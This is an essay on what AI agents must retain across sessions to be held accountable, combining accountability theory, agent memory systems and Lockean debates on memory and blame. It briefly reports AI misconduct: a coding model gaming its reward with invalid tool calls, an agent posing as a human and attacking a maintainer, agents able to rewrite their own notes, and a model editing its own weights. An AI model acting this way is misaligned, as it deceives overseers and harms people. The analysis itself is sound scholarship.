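# Memory and persistence as conditions for holding AI agents accountable

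## What accountability asks of an agent

Accountability means requiring someone to explain what they did and to bear the consequences if the explanation fails. It assumes that whoever acted, whether a minister, doctor, company or employee, is still there afterwards to answer. AI agents, software systems that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human supervision, do not always meet this condition. Many start each task with nothing retained from the last, while others keep notes, search old records or run for months. What an agent can answer for, learn from or commit to depends partly on what persists from one occasion to the next and on who holds it.

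### The refund case

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks a shop's AI agent on Monday whether her warranty covers a $240 repair. The agent wrongly tells her it does not. She objects, and the agent promises to review the matter by Friday. She pays for the repair in the meantime. On Thursday, having heard nothing, she complains and asks for her money back, and a new session of the agent answers.

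A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay the same while the model is in use. Its context is the text it can read while it produces its next output, including the shop's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the surrounding software supplies. A session is one continuous run that starts with an empty context. When Monday's session ends, its context is lost and the weights are the same as before it began. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who turn to language models for advice, calls the underlying model stateless for this reason. The model processes each call independently and has access to a past conversation only if someone adds outside storage,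 such as a database or a log.

So what the customer meets on Thursday depends on what the shop has built around the model. There are four versions of the case.

- Version A: nothing carries over. Thursday's session has the same weights and the same general instructions as Monday's, and all it has to go on about Monday is the customer's word.
- Version B: the company keeps an action log, a record of what the agent did, which the agent cannot read. A manager who opens it will find both the wrong answer and the promise.
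- Version C: the agent reads stored notes. Monday's session left a line such as "repair not covered, review promised by Friday", and the software places that line in Thursday's context.
- Version D: the complaint has changed the model's weights. The company has trained the model on it before a session replies, so the agent is now less likely to misread the warranty for anyone, though it may hold no record of this customer or of the promise.

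The agent could say "I am sorry about what I told you on Monday" in all four versions, though what led it to say so would be very different in each. More memory is not always better. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, points out that an assistant that resets can be wrong without making the error last. In version C, Thursday's session may read "repair not covered", take it for an established fact and repeat the mistake. A record also differs from a memory. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats memory of any kind as stored information that affects an agent's later decisions, commitments and identity. By that test, the log in version B is part of the company's memory but not the agent's.

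### An actor and a forum

A widely used definition of accountability comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007) developed it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* to establish whether officials and agencies of the European Union were accountable. Under this definition, an actor owes a forum an account of what it did and why that was justified. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. In the refund case, it might be the customer, the shop's manager or a small-claims court.

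Bovens is strict about what falls outside the definition, and two of his exclusions bear directly on the four versions. Transparency is not enough, because open records do not guarantee that any particular forum examines them. The log in version B holds nobody to account until someone opens it and starts asking. Control is not enough either. Orders and incentives steer conduct without any procedure in which the actor explains itself, and retraining the model, as in version D, is on its own a form of control. (People also use "accountable" as a word of praise for officials who behave openly and well, which Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, treats as a separate concept, accountability as a virtue.)

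Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of a sanction, is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating already amount to accountability. Bovens sides with those who require a possible sanction, though he prefers the broader word "consequences", which includes rewards and informal penalties such as bad publicity. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same requirement to AI. If they are right, an agent might explain flawlessly on Thursday what it did on Monday and still not be accountable, because nothing the forum decides can affect it.

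Consequences also differ in how much memory they require. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) lists four remedies drawn from work on public services: putting the error right, penalising those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. The shop can repay the $240 even though its agent retains nothing, but to guarantee that the failure will not recur, something has to change and stay changed. Kun includes such a change in the accountability process. After the forum has given its judgement and sanction, the final step is to update the AI, because he thinks accountability exists to steer future behaviour through reward and punishment.

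For Kun, the actor who must answer is typically a developer, an operator or a policymaker. Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for a software agent itself to give accounts, demand them from others and improve as a result. Bovens's framework allows for either, since his actor may be a person or an organisation. He also notes that officials in large organisations often leave before anyone can see that their ideas have failed, so a forum finds that many people contributed to the decision and some of them have gone. One of his solutions is to hold the organisation itself to account, since it has its own legal standing and remains when its staff leave. In much the same way, the shop remains when its agent's sessions end. It can answer for Monday in every version of the case, although in version A it would have almost nothing on which to base its answer.

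### Three senses of responsibility

Bovens describes an accountability arrangement but does not try to explain what makes someone a fitting target of blame, which is a question for moral philosophy. Shoemaker (2011) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that a complete theory of moral responsibility needs three separate conceptions of it.

Attributability means that an act expresses the agent's own values or character. Someone who called the shop's agent stingy for turning down doubtful claims in thousands of conversations would be making a judgement of this kind. Answerability means that others can fairly demand the agent's reasons, such as why it told a customer the repair was not covered when the warranty lists it. Accountability, in Shoemaker's sense, means that the agent is open to blame, sanction or a duty to make amends. Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's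 later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, explains that attributability concerns character, answerability concerns judgement, and accountability concerns the regard a person shows for others. We also respond to each with different emotions, admiring or disdaining a character, approving or disapproving of a judgement, and feeling anger or gratitude at the way someone has treated us.

Shoemaker holds that an agent can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A psychopath can deserve contempt for his cruelty and yet be the wrong target for angry blame, because someone who blames him in this way demands that he grasp what he has done to another person, and he lacks the empathy to do so. An AI system might likewise meet the conditions for one kind of responsibility but not another.

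In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Much of the argument concerns two of Shoemaker's stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In one, George gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs, and she attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker thinks the stories show two kinds of responsibility, but Smith sees one kind and two offences of very different seriousness. To support this, she changes the first story so that Martha finally loses her temper about the flowers. George has not changed, so it would be strange if he had just become responsible in a new sense. This seems a fair objection to this pair of examples, but it is weaker against the case of the psychopath, where the difference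 lies in the wrongdoer's capacities rather than in anyone's reaction.

The disagreement between Smith and Shoemaker affects how much would have to persist. If Smith is right, whatever makes an agent answerable also makes it a possible target of blame. Her requirement is low, since the agent need not remember its reasons as long as it had some and we can reasonably expect it to defend them. On Shoemaker's view, blame also requires an ability to take up the injured person's point of view. We would then have to ask whether the agent must have that ability on Thursday, when the customer complains, or only on Monday, when it acted.

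The word "accountability" has two uses. Bovens uses it for the whole process, including both the questioning and the consequences, while Shoemaker reserves it for liability to blame and sanction. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns the people who supervise AI agents, puts the two parts in a sensible order. The supervisor first owes an answer, and can be blamed only if that answer fails.

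### Looking back and looking forward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes forward-looking from backward-looking reasons for holding someone responsible. On a forward-looking account, we hold people responsible to bring about better conduct. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is just asking whom we should punish or reward to have the intended effect. J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in 1961. On a backward-looking account, blame is a response to what a particular person did, whether or not blaming them does any good.

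R. Jay Wallace objects that the forward-looking view shifts attention away from the wrongdoer. Under this view, we must consider everyone our responses might influence, and in unusual circumstances that could justify treating a person we know to be innocent as guilty. Manuel Vargas tries to keep the view's advantages while avoiding that result by justifying the general system of praise and blame as a way to develop people's moral capacities.

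In the refund case, the two kinds of reason lead to different judgments of version D, where the agent has improved and may recall nothing. Someone who cares only about future customers should be content with it. Someone who thinks the customer's resentment must be directed at the right target will ask whether the agent that replies on Thursday is the same one that misled her on Monday. Better warranty advice does not answer that question, and neither do the notes in version C, since a new employee could read the same notes.

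Cranefield and Oren use "forward-looking responsibility" in a different sense, for a duty still to be carried out, which here is the review due on Friday. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) uses the phrase in much the same way for promises, contracts and commitments, and contrasts it with backward-looking blame and punishment. Like John Locke, the paper holds that both kinds of responsibility depend on a person who persists through time.

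### Can an AI system be responsible at all?

Philosophers dispute whether any current AI system is a moral agent. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. The accommodating camp holds that a sufficiently complex system could in principle have what moral agency requires, such as rationality and the capacity for normative judgement. Sceptics reply that present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) sides with the sceptics, arguing that responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments and that a system that generates text by probabilistic prediction cannot bear them. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, is more hopeful and uses existing accounts of human responsibility to work out how far we might hold machines responsible.

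*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that being accountable is a status, like being a company director, which institutions confer on those they expect to be able to justify their conduct and face consequences. It argues that AI systems lack the capacities for that role because nobody can sue or punish them and they feel no remorse. Present law prevents anyone from suing an AI system, but the law could change, as it did to make companies liable to suit. The lack of remorse is harder to remedy. The paper does show how an AI agent's actions can leave no one to hold accountable. The researchers used 20 diagnostic questions to examine public documents about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, including a report that one such agent attacked a volunteer maintainer after a software project rejected its code. They found 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability. The agent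 had been operating under an invented human identity, and it was the only actor anyone could identify.

Without settling any of this, we can ask what an AI system would have to carry over from Monday if it met every other requirement for being responsible. If the answer is something that today's agents lack, the sceptics gain another argument. If ordinary stored notes would do, the sceptics may still be right, but not because agents forget. The question also matters in practice to the shop and to the customer who wants her $240, regardless of what philosophers decide, because somebody has to keep whatever information the process needs.

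### Five practices

What accountability requires may depend on what people are trying to do. To explain what an agent did on Monday, someone needs access to what happened and why, and a log might supply at least the first of these. Blame seems to require a closer link between whoever acted and whoever hears the complaint, and perhaps an ability to change afterwards. For a promise to be kept on Friday, the session running then needs to know about it and have some reason to keep it, and a calendar entry might provide the knowledge. Punishment meant to deter must either change what produces the agent's later behaviour or, as a threat, be something the agent can consider when it acts. Reputation depends mostly on other people's memories. Customers have to remember how a shop's agent treated them and recognise it when they meet it again, but the agent could have a bad reputation without any record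 of how it got one.

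## What an AI agent carries from one session to the next

All these practices depend on what passes from one session to another. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists three ways that use can change a deployed system's later behavior: stored memories, instructions that the agent revises, and updated weights. Memories and instructions are text and affect an answer only if the software puts them back into the context, whereas new weights can affect any answer.

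### Context and its summaries

Within a session, the agent needs no separate memory. If Monday's customer gives her order number at the start and asks about "that order" ten minutes later, the number is still in the context. The shop, the customer and the agent all add to the context. The agent normally cannot delete any of it, and none of it outlasts the session.

A model can read only a limited amount at once, so a long session eventually fills the context. Many systems then have a language model replace the older messages with a summary, a step developers call compaction. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) explains that this loses information because the model has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the later questions will be. Whatever the summary leaves out is lost unless the software has saved the original messages elsewhere. Users of OpenClaw describe the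 effect as sudden, with an agent asking them about a feature it has just built.

*Always-On Agents* also notes that a compressed summary may lose the exact date or reference number that a later action needs, yet still score well on general tests of recall. For example, "Customer unhappy about repair cost, follow-up promised" is a fair account of Monday's session, but it omits the $240 and the Friday deadline.

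### Notes and files: the OpenClaw example

To keep something beyond the session, the agent or its software has to write it down. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how OpenClaw does this. In the study, six OpenClaw agents ran for two weeks while twenty researchers used them and tried to make them fail. Each agent had an email account, access to a chat server and its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with 20 gigabytes of storage.

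An OpenClaw agent's memory consists of plain text files. OpenClaw copies a set of these files into the context on every turn, which is each time it calls on the model to act. AGENTS.md contains the operating instructions, and SOUL.md sets out the agent's persona, tone and limits. IDENTITY.md gives its name and self-description, USER.md has facts about the user, TOOLS.md has notes on local tools, and HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist for regular check-ins. OpenClaw cuts off any file longer than a set limit, by default 20,000 characters, so text can drop out of the context even if no one deleted it.

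The agent records what it learns from experience in two further kinds of file. MEMORY.md holds preferences, important decisions and lasting facts. OpenClaw loads it in private sessions but never in group chats, so an agent may have access to a record of a promise when talking to its owner but not when talking to a group. The agent also keeps running notes in a dated log for each day. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the logs for today and yesterday are read at the start of a session. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the software probably does not load them itself, though they could not confirm this from the source code. Instead, the standard version of AGENTS.md instructs the agent to read them. The agent therefore seems to get yesterday's notes only if the model follows that instruction.

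To guard against losses from compaction, OpenClaw runs a silent extra turn as the context nears its limit, prompting the agent to save anything important to its files. This turn runs once per compaction and is skipped if the agent doesn't have permission to write to its workspace.

The agent can rewrite all of these files, including its own operating instructions. Agents are supposed only to add to the daily logs, but nothing enforced this rule in the study, where they could modify any file in their workspace. The owner can also edit the files, and other people can try to talk the agent into changing them, as in the conflict over the memory file of an agent called Ash. This makes the notes weaker evidence of what happened, because the agent whose conduct is in question wrote them and can revise them.

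Shapira and colleagues also found the system's memory across sessions "fairly unreliable", though they expected it to improve quickly. With separate files, one can survive the loss of another, which is why Menon's own system, soul.py, keeps identity and memory apart. This is awkward for anyone with a complaint, because an agent that loses MEMORY.md but keeps SOUL.md will sound much as it did before and have no notes of what it did.

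### Retrieval memory

Stored text soon outgrows the context window, so many systems search it and retrieve only the parts that seem relevant. OpenClaw gives its agents a search tool that covers all their memory files. It combines keyword matching with a comparison of meanings, so a search for "boiler repair" might also find a note about "fixing the heating". The agent retrieves a note only if it runs a search and the search finds that note. An old note may match the search as well as the later note that corrected it.

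ChatGPT offers a similar feature to the general public. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected services such as Gmail. It looks for this material only when doing so is likely to improve a response. It saves some memories at the user's request and others on its own. A newer version continually updates a broader summary of the user instead of keeping an explicit list.

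Users can correct or delete what ChatGPT has stored, but the information may exist in several places. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and deleting the memory does not change the chat. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Temporary chats do not create or update memories. ChatGPT may list the past chats or memories that contributed to an answer below it, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete, so users may get only a partial explanation of why ChatGPT said something.

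### Acting on an outdated fact

Even when the relevant fact is in the context, an agent may act on a stale or incomplete version of it. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this state drift. They first looked for it in a version of an existing test that puts all the necessary evidence in the prompt, so a failed search could not cause errors. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 questions and got 36 wrong. Two AI judges from different model families agreed that 16 of the 36 errors were state drift, making it the largest category.

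In one case, a user had talked at length about a 20-gallon fish tank, described a 5-gallon one, and mentioned just once a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. When the user later asked how many tanks there were, including the one for the child, the model answered two instead of three. Step-by-step reasoning does not seem to prevent such errors. Switching it on for 50 such questions changed the model's accuracy from 84% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

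Fan and colleagues then built their own benchmark of 234 scenarios about research projects, shopping and personal finance, with 322 questions. The shorter scenarios have about 165 turns over 18 sessions and the longer ones about 600 turns over 38. Each begins as a list of events, such as a new rule, a revised figure or an exception that lapses, which a language model turns into conversation. Because the events are explicit, a program can work out both the correct answer and the wrong answer a careless reader would give, for example by trusting the figure that came up most often. The researchers could therefore separate failures to track changes from other mistakes. They also included scenarios in which the original decision still stood and the mistake was to abandon it.

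With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of the questions correctly and gave the careless reader's answer to 64%. The best model tested in this way, GPT-5.4-Nano, got 27.7% right. The best existing memory system raised DeepSeek's score only to 19.9%. The researchers' own system, which marks a stored fact as superseded when a later one replaces it, reached 36.3%. They acknowledge that its advantage may be inflated because they designed it around the kinds of mistake the benchmark tests for.

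A simpler remedy worked better. Before answering, the model had to write out how each relevant value had changed, with turn numbers, and then apply fixed rules such as "later supersedes earlier". On a sample of 60 scenarios, this raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points across six memory and search systems, to between 57% and 75%. The structure accounted for 15 to 32 points of the gain, and giving the model extra text accounted for the rest. The model did worse with a general 250-word summary, written without seeing the question, than with no help, which supports Menon's point about compaction.

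These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because the scenarios contain deliberate traps and the models are small or inexpensive. Two human annotators who checked a dozen hard cases also found less drift than the AI judge did. Still, the result matters for version C of the refund case. If the shop's files contain "repair not covered" in three places and "checked again, covered" in one, a session that reads all four lines may still rely on the three wrong ones.

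### Commitments, schedules and permissions

An agent may carry more than facts about the past from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents* uses the broader term "persistent state", which also covers open tasks, permissions, login credentials, records of where information came from, and the conditions under which an agent should act unprompted. For example, a half-finished purchase or a password that nobody has cancelled can affect what an agent does next, though few people would call either a memory. By the paper's definition, an agent that runs once a day is "always-on" if earlier sessions affect what it does.

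The survey proposes six questions to ask of any stored item:

- Who authorised it to influence what the agent does?
- Which users, tasks and periods does it apply to?
- Can it change or expire?
- Where did it come from?
- Can anyone undo its effects?
- Is it merely information, or something for the agent to carry out?

A reader can answer hardly any of these questions from the line in version C, "repair not covered, review promised by Friday". The line does not show whether the agent checked the warranty or guessed, or whether the shop had authorised the agent to promise a review.

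Researchers have studied how to store information much more than how to correct its effects. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieval and 200 with writing, but only 88 deal with auditing and 66 with forgetting. Just 27 offer a way to roll back decisions based on stored information, and none reports how well recovery worked after something had gone wrong. The survey describes these counts as rough estimates, but its searches deliberately favoured work on governance, so they are unlikely to explain the imbalance. The survey accepts that temporary notes can simply be overwritten, but not stored information with serious consequences. If other sessions had turned away customers because of Monday's note, the shop could correct the note and still not know whom to repay.

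A task list also does nothing until something starts the agent. OpenClaw does this in two ways. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts the agent every 30 minutes to check HEARTBEAT.md, and if nothing needs attention, the agent gives a set reply that the software hides. Scheduled jobs run at chosen times and can start a separate session without the main conversation's history, so their instructions or files must include any details they need. Both mechanisms had bugs during the study by Shapira and colleagues, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Even after an upgrade fixed some of these bugs, the researchers did not see agents use these tools to pursue a goal over time unless a person explicitly told them to.

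An agent's permissions are separate from its notes about them. TOOLS.md may describe which tools an agent should use, but editing it neither grants nor removes access. The surrounding system controls access through accounts, passwords and settings, and access lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. An agent's notes can therefore be out of date, listing access it has lost or omitting access it still has.

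### Changed weights

A conversation normally doesn't change a model's weights, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* argues that this is a good thing for now. If every piece of feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time.

Continual learning means changing a model's weights based on what happens after deployment. People also use the term for systems that save notes or revise their prompts, but Arize's *What Is Continual Learning?* excludes these because they change the model's input, not the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so that after six months it is no longer the model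 that evaluators tested.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities. A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training that reduces errors on new examples can also change the values that older skills depend on, unless developers take precautions. Toloka, a company that supplies AI training data, gives the example of a model that learns to recognise birds and then trains on mammals, after which its accuracy on birds falls almost to chance. Developers measure the loss by retesting the model on each earlier task and comparing the result with its best previous score. One remedy, elastic weight consolidation (2017), limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal as adapting from an agent's accumulated experience while keeping its prior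 abilities. Without protection for earlier learning, a shop that trained its agent to stop misreading warranties might undo a correction it had made the month before.

At least one company already updates a deployed model from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from users' interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and penalties, and adjusts all the model's weights accordingly. It tests each new version for any loss of ability before releasing it. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor used the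 same approach earlier on Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types.

This resembles version D of the refund case, except that the model learns from many users at once. The signal from users is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress, so a single complaint would make very little difference. The model also does not always learn what its developer intended. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor corrected both problems by changing how it calculated the rewards.

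OpenAI's process for training on conversations is slower. It may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, but by default it does not train on content from business accounts.

In these cases, the developer decides what changes. In November, *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reported an experiment that tested whether an agent could change its own weights. Researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers to maths problems. The model identified an internal pattern that distinguished its finished answers from those it had run out of room to complete, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026), a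 commentary on the same research, adds that the model could repair a deliberately damaged version of itself. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had no access to their models' weights because they reached the models through an online service. They could rewrite all of SOUL.md without changing the weights.

### The channels compared

In this table, a reset is the start of a new session.

| Channel | Does it survive a reset? | Can it be copied? | Can the agent alter it? |
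|---|---|---|---|
| Text in context | No | Yes, while the session lasts or if the software saves a transcript | It can add text but not normally delete any |
| Summary of a full context | Only if the software saves it | Yes, but without the details it omits | A model writes it; later changes depend on the software |
| Notes and files | Yes | Yes, exactly | Yes in OpenClaw, including its own instructions |
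| Retrieval memory | Yes, but it returns only if a search finds it | Yes | Often; ChatGPT's users can also correct and delete entries |
| Task lists and schedules | Yes, but they need something to start the agent | Yes, though two copies may do the same task twice | Yes in OpenClaw |
| Permissions and credentials | Yes, until they expire or someone revokes them | A password can be; an account setting may not carry over | Only if the system gives it that power |
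| Weights | Yes | Yes, by whoever holds the file | Not normally; one model has done so in an experiment |

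## Whether responsibility for an act requires remembering it

People also forget things they have done, and philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether someone can be responsible for an act he no longer remembers. Courts face the same question whenever a defendant says, truthfully or not, that he remembers nothing of the crime. Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate the ways forgetting might matter. It might affect whether the defendant is the same person who committed the crime, what he deserves, whether he can understand his punishment, or how well he can govern himself.

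### Locke's account of a person

The classic argument for a memory condition comes from a chapter Locke added to the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He distinguishes a man from a person, though we normally treat them as the same thing. A man is a living human animal, and he remains the same man as long as the same life continues, even though the matter in his body changes. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times, and Locke thinks it can do so only through consciousness. A person therefore extends exactly as far back as his consciousness of past thoughts and actions.

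Locke imagines the soul of a prince, with all the prince's memories, entering the body of a cobbler. The neighbours would see the same cobbler, but Locke holds that he would be the same person as the prince, and accountable only for what the prince had done. Locke had also met a man who believed that his soul had once been Socrates's. Locke says that even if this were true, the man was not the same person as Socrates, because he was not conscious of anything Socrates did.

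Locke calls "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to assign actions, and their merit or guilt, to whoever should answer for them. He argues that punishing Socrates awake for something he thought only in his sleep would be as unjust as punishing a man for what his identical twin did. He also sees no difference between punishing someone now for an offence in a previous life, of which he can have no consciousness, and creating him miserable.

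Ordinary lapses of memory are compatible with this view. Locke admits that nobody has his whole past in mind at once, and that a memory sometimes comes back after twenty years. But he holds that an act someone can never remember again belongs to the same man but to a different person. He thinks the law reflects this distinction, since it does not punish a sane man for what he did when mad.

The drunkard is a harder case for Locke, because courts punish a man for what he did when drunk even if he remembers none of it the next day. Locke thinks courts are right to refuse the excuse, because the prosecution can prove what the man did but the man cannot prove that he has forgotten it. But Locke thinks it reasonable to expect that on the Day of Judgement, when God knows every heart, no one will answer for what he knows nothing of.

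This argument defends the courts, but it implies that some of the people they punish don't deserve it. It also implies that if we had a reliable test for memory loss, we would have to let the drunkard who forgot his act go, which few people would accept. Even an honest drunkard could not be sure that he qualified for release. Bernecker points out in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* that a person usually cannot tell by introspection whether a memory is gone for good or is out of reach until something prompts it.

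### Butler's circle and Reid's officer

Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736) makes the best-known objection. It argues that consciousness of being the same person presupposes that one is the same person, just as knowledge presupposes truth, and so cannot be what makes one the same person. Suppose two sisters both seem to remember breaking a vase, but only one of them did. Her memory is real, and her sister's is mistaken, because she is the one who broke it. We have to settle which sister is the person who broke the vase before we can tell which memory is genuine. Ayers notes that Leibniz had made much the same point earlier, though less elegantly.

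Locke had noticed something close to the difficulty. He could not rule out that a mind might represent an act as its own when another agent had done it. He trusted that God, being good, would not let such an error transfer from one agent to another the consciousness that brings reward or punishment with it. Later philosophers, without appealing to God, replaced memory in the definition with an apparent memory that derives, by the right kind of causal route, from an experience somebody had. This definition doesn't assume in advance that the two people are the same, but its defenders still have to explain which causal routes are of the right kind.

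Butler has another argument, which would stand even if that repair worked. Remembering or forgetting an act cannot change the fact that a living being did it. This seems plainly true, but it doesn't fully answer Locke, who could agree that the same man broke the window and still deny that he is the person who should answer for it. Butler would reply that our consciousness is never the same from one moment to the next, so if it alone made the person, nobody could rightly hold himself responsible for anything he did yesterday.

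Thomas Reid, who in 1785 declared his complete agreement with Butler, added a case that is harder to evade than ordinary forgetting. Most of us have forgotten some trip to the shops, and it seems absurd to conclude that someone else went. But as *The Lockean Memory Theory of Personal Identity* observes, a defender of Locke can accept that conclusion and say that the shopper was a different self. That may be strange, but it is not contradictory. Reid's case, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, is meant to show that Locke's theory leads to a contradiction.

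A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer who captures an enemy standard in his first campaign, and late in life he becomes a general. When he took the standard he remembered the flogging. As a general he remembers taking the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. The argument then runs:

1. The general remembers what the young officer did, so by Locke's test they are the same person.
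2. The young officer remembers what happened to the boy, so they are the same person.
3. If the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer the same person as the boy, then the general is the same person as the boy.
4. The general has no memory of what happened to the boy, so by Locke's test they are not the same person.

Steps 3 and 4 cannot both be true, because identity is transitive and direct memory is not. Reid concludes, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, that memory is "neither necessary nor sufficient for personal identity".

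The usual solution is to let memories overlap. Two stages of a life belong to the same person if a series of stages connects them, each remembering something of the one before. The general remembers the officer and the officer remembered the boy, so the general and the boy are the same person even though the general doesn't remember the boy. Step 4 then no longer follows, which removes the contradiction.

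The drunkard's case shows that the repair must be stated carefully. Suppose he eats breakfast on Friday, breaks a window that night while drunk, and wakes on Saturday with no memory of the evening. A chain that runs only backwards from Saturday reaches breakfast but not the window, because he never later remembers breaking it. To include the window, the links must run in both directions, from Saturday back to breakfast and then forward to Friday night, when he still remembered breakfast.

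With that adjustment, the theory gives sensible answers about personal identity, but it no longer requires a person to remember an act to be the one who did it. That requirement made Locke's view interesting for questions of blame. The general is now the same person as the boy who robbed the orchard, even though he has forgotten the theft. Anyone who thinks he should not answer for it needs a further argument that identity is not enough for responsibility.

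### Whether forgetting changes what someone deserves

Birch (2000), in *Memory and Punishment*, argues that a wrongdoer remains responsible for an act, and so liable to punishment, only if he keeps some memory of doing it and of himself and his life at the time. Birch therefore thinks that an offender who has lost all memory of the period in which he committed an offence should not be liable to punishment for it, even if he remembers most of his life and his character and moral beliefs have hardly changed. Birch holds this even though, on the rope theory, the offender is plainly the same person.

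The opposing view is that someone who does wrong remains responsible for it unless a mental catastrophe destroys his capacity to be responsible for anything. Birch argues that this view is incompatible with retributivism, which justifies punishment as something offenders deserve, and that judges should consider memory when sentencing.

In *Amnesia and Punishment*, McDougal (2024) objects that the arguments for tying desert to memory rest on implausible assumptions, and that the view would let offenders manipulate how much punishment they deserve. On that view, a thief who took an amnesia drug on the way home would deserve less punishment than an accomplice who threw his dose away.

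The natural reply, excusing only those who forget through no fault of their own, can conflict with the memory condition itself. Bernecker describes two people accused of the same wrong. One lost his memory innocently, which may count as evidence that he is unfit to stand trial or as a reason to reduce his responsibility. The other took a forgetting pill before he acted, and Bernecker, citing Birch, says that his memory loss does not help his case. Most people would probably agree. But if the pill also erases his memory of taking it, then holding the loss against him because he chose it means holding him responsible for a choice he cannot remember, which the memory condition was supposed to forbid.

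The line between innocent and deliberate forgetting is also less sharp than the example of a pill suggests. Bernecker reviews experiments in which some people were asked to forget material they had just learned or recalled. In one, those asked to forget later recalled about 24% fewer personal events from the previous week than those asked to remember. Someone who repeatedly avoids thinking about a cruel act he committed may therefore be partly the cause of his own forgetting. Forgetting can also be negligent. If a person knows that he forgets appointments and doesn't bother to keep a calendar, Bernecker thinks we can trace our blame to that earlier failure, much as we blame a man for what he does drunk because he chose to drink. This seems a better reason than Locke's for punishing the drunkard, because it doesn't depend on his being unable to prove what he has forgotten.

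If forgetting a crime does not change what a person deserves, we still have to explain why punishing an amnesiac makes us uneasy. McDougal argues that the amnesiac has a special claim to mercy. Without access to his past motives, he cannot fully understand his part in bringing the punishment on himself, or fit the decision to commit the crime into a story of his life that makes sense to him. This explains our unease without making him innocent. It also fits how we would expect him to respond to a lighter sentence. If a judge halved the amnesiac's sentence, he would have reason to be grateful, whereas an innocent man could fairly complain about the remaining half.

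Pruss (2025), in *Punishment and amnesia*, comes at desert from the other side. Imagine a hero who loses her memory of a rescue because of an injury she suffered in carrying it out. It would obviously still be right to reward her. If amnesia doesn't automatically cancel what she deserves for a good act, Pruss argues, it doesn't automatically cancel what a criminal deserves for a bad one. The case strikes directly at Locke, who applied his condition to reward as well as punishment. Someone on Birch's side might answer that we need a much stronger reason to hurt a person than to give her a medal, and that we might honour the hero to show gratitude or encourage others. That weakens the comparison a little. But people who gave the medal would surely say that she had earned it, and the word "automatically" keeps Pruss's conclusion modest enough to survive. (Whether someone becomes less blameworthy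 as his character changes, a topic close to that of Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, is a separate matter, since people can forget without changing and change without forgetting.)

### Responsibility without one lasting agent

Locke, Butler and Reid disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, but they all assume that someone must be the same person who acted to be responsible for the act. Sebo questions this assumption in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that each of us becomes a new moral agent every few seconds. He argues that nearly all of our ordinary practice would remain, because we already hold people responsible in several ways for things they did not do.

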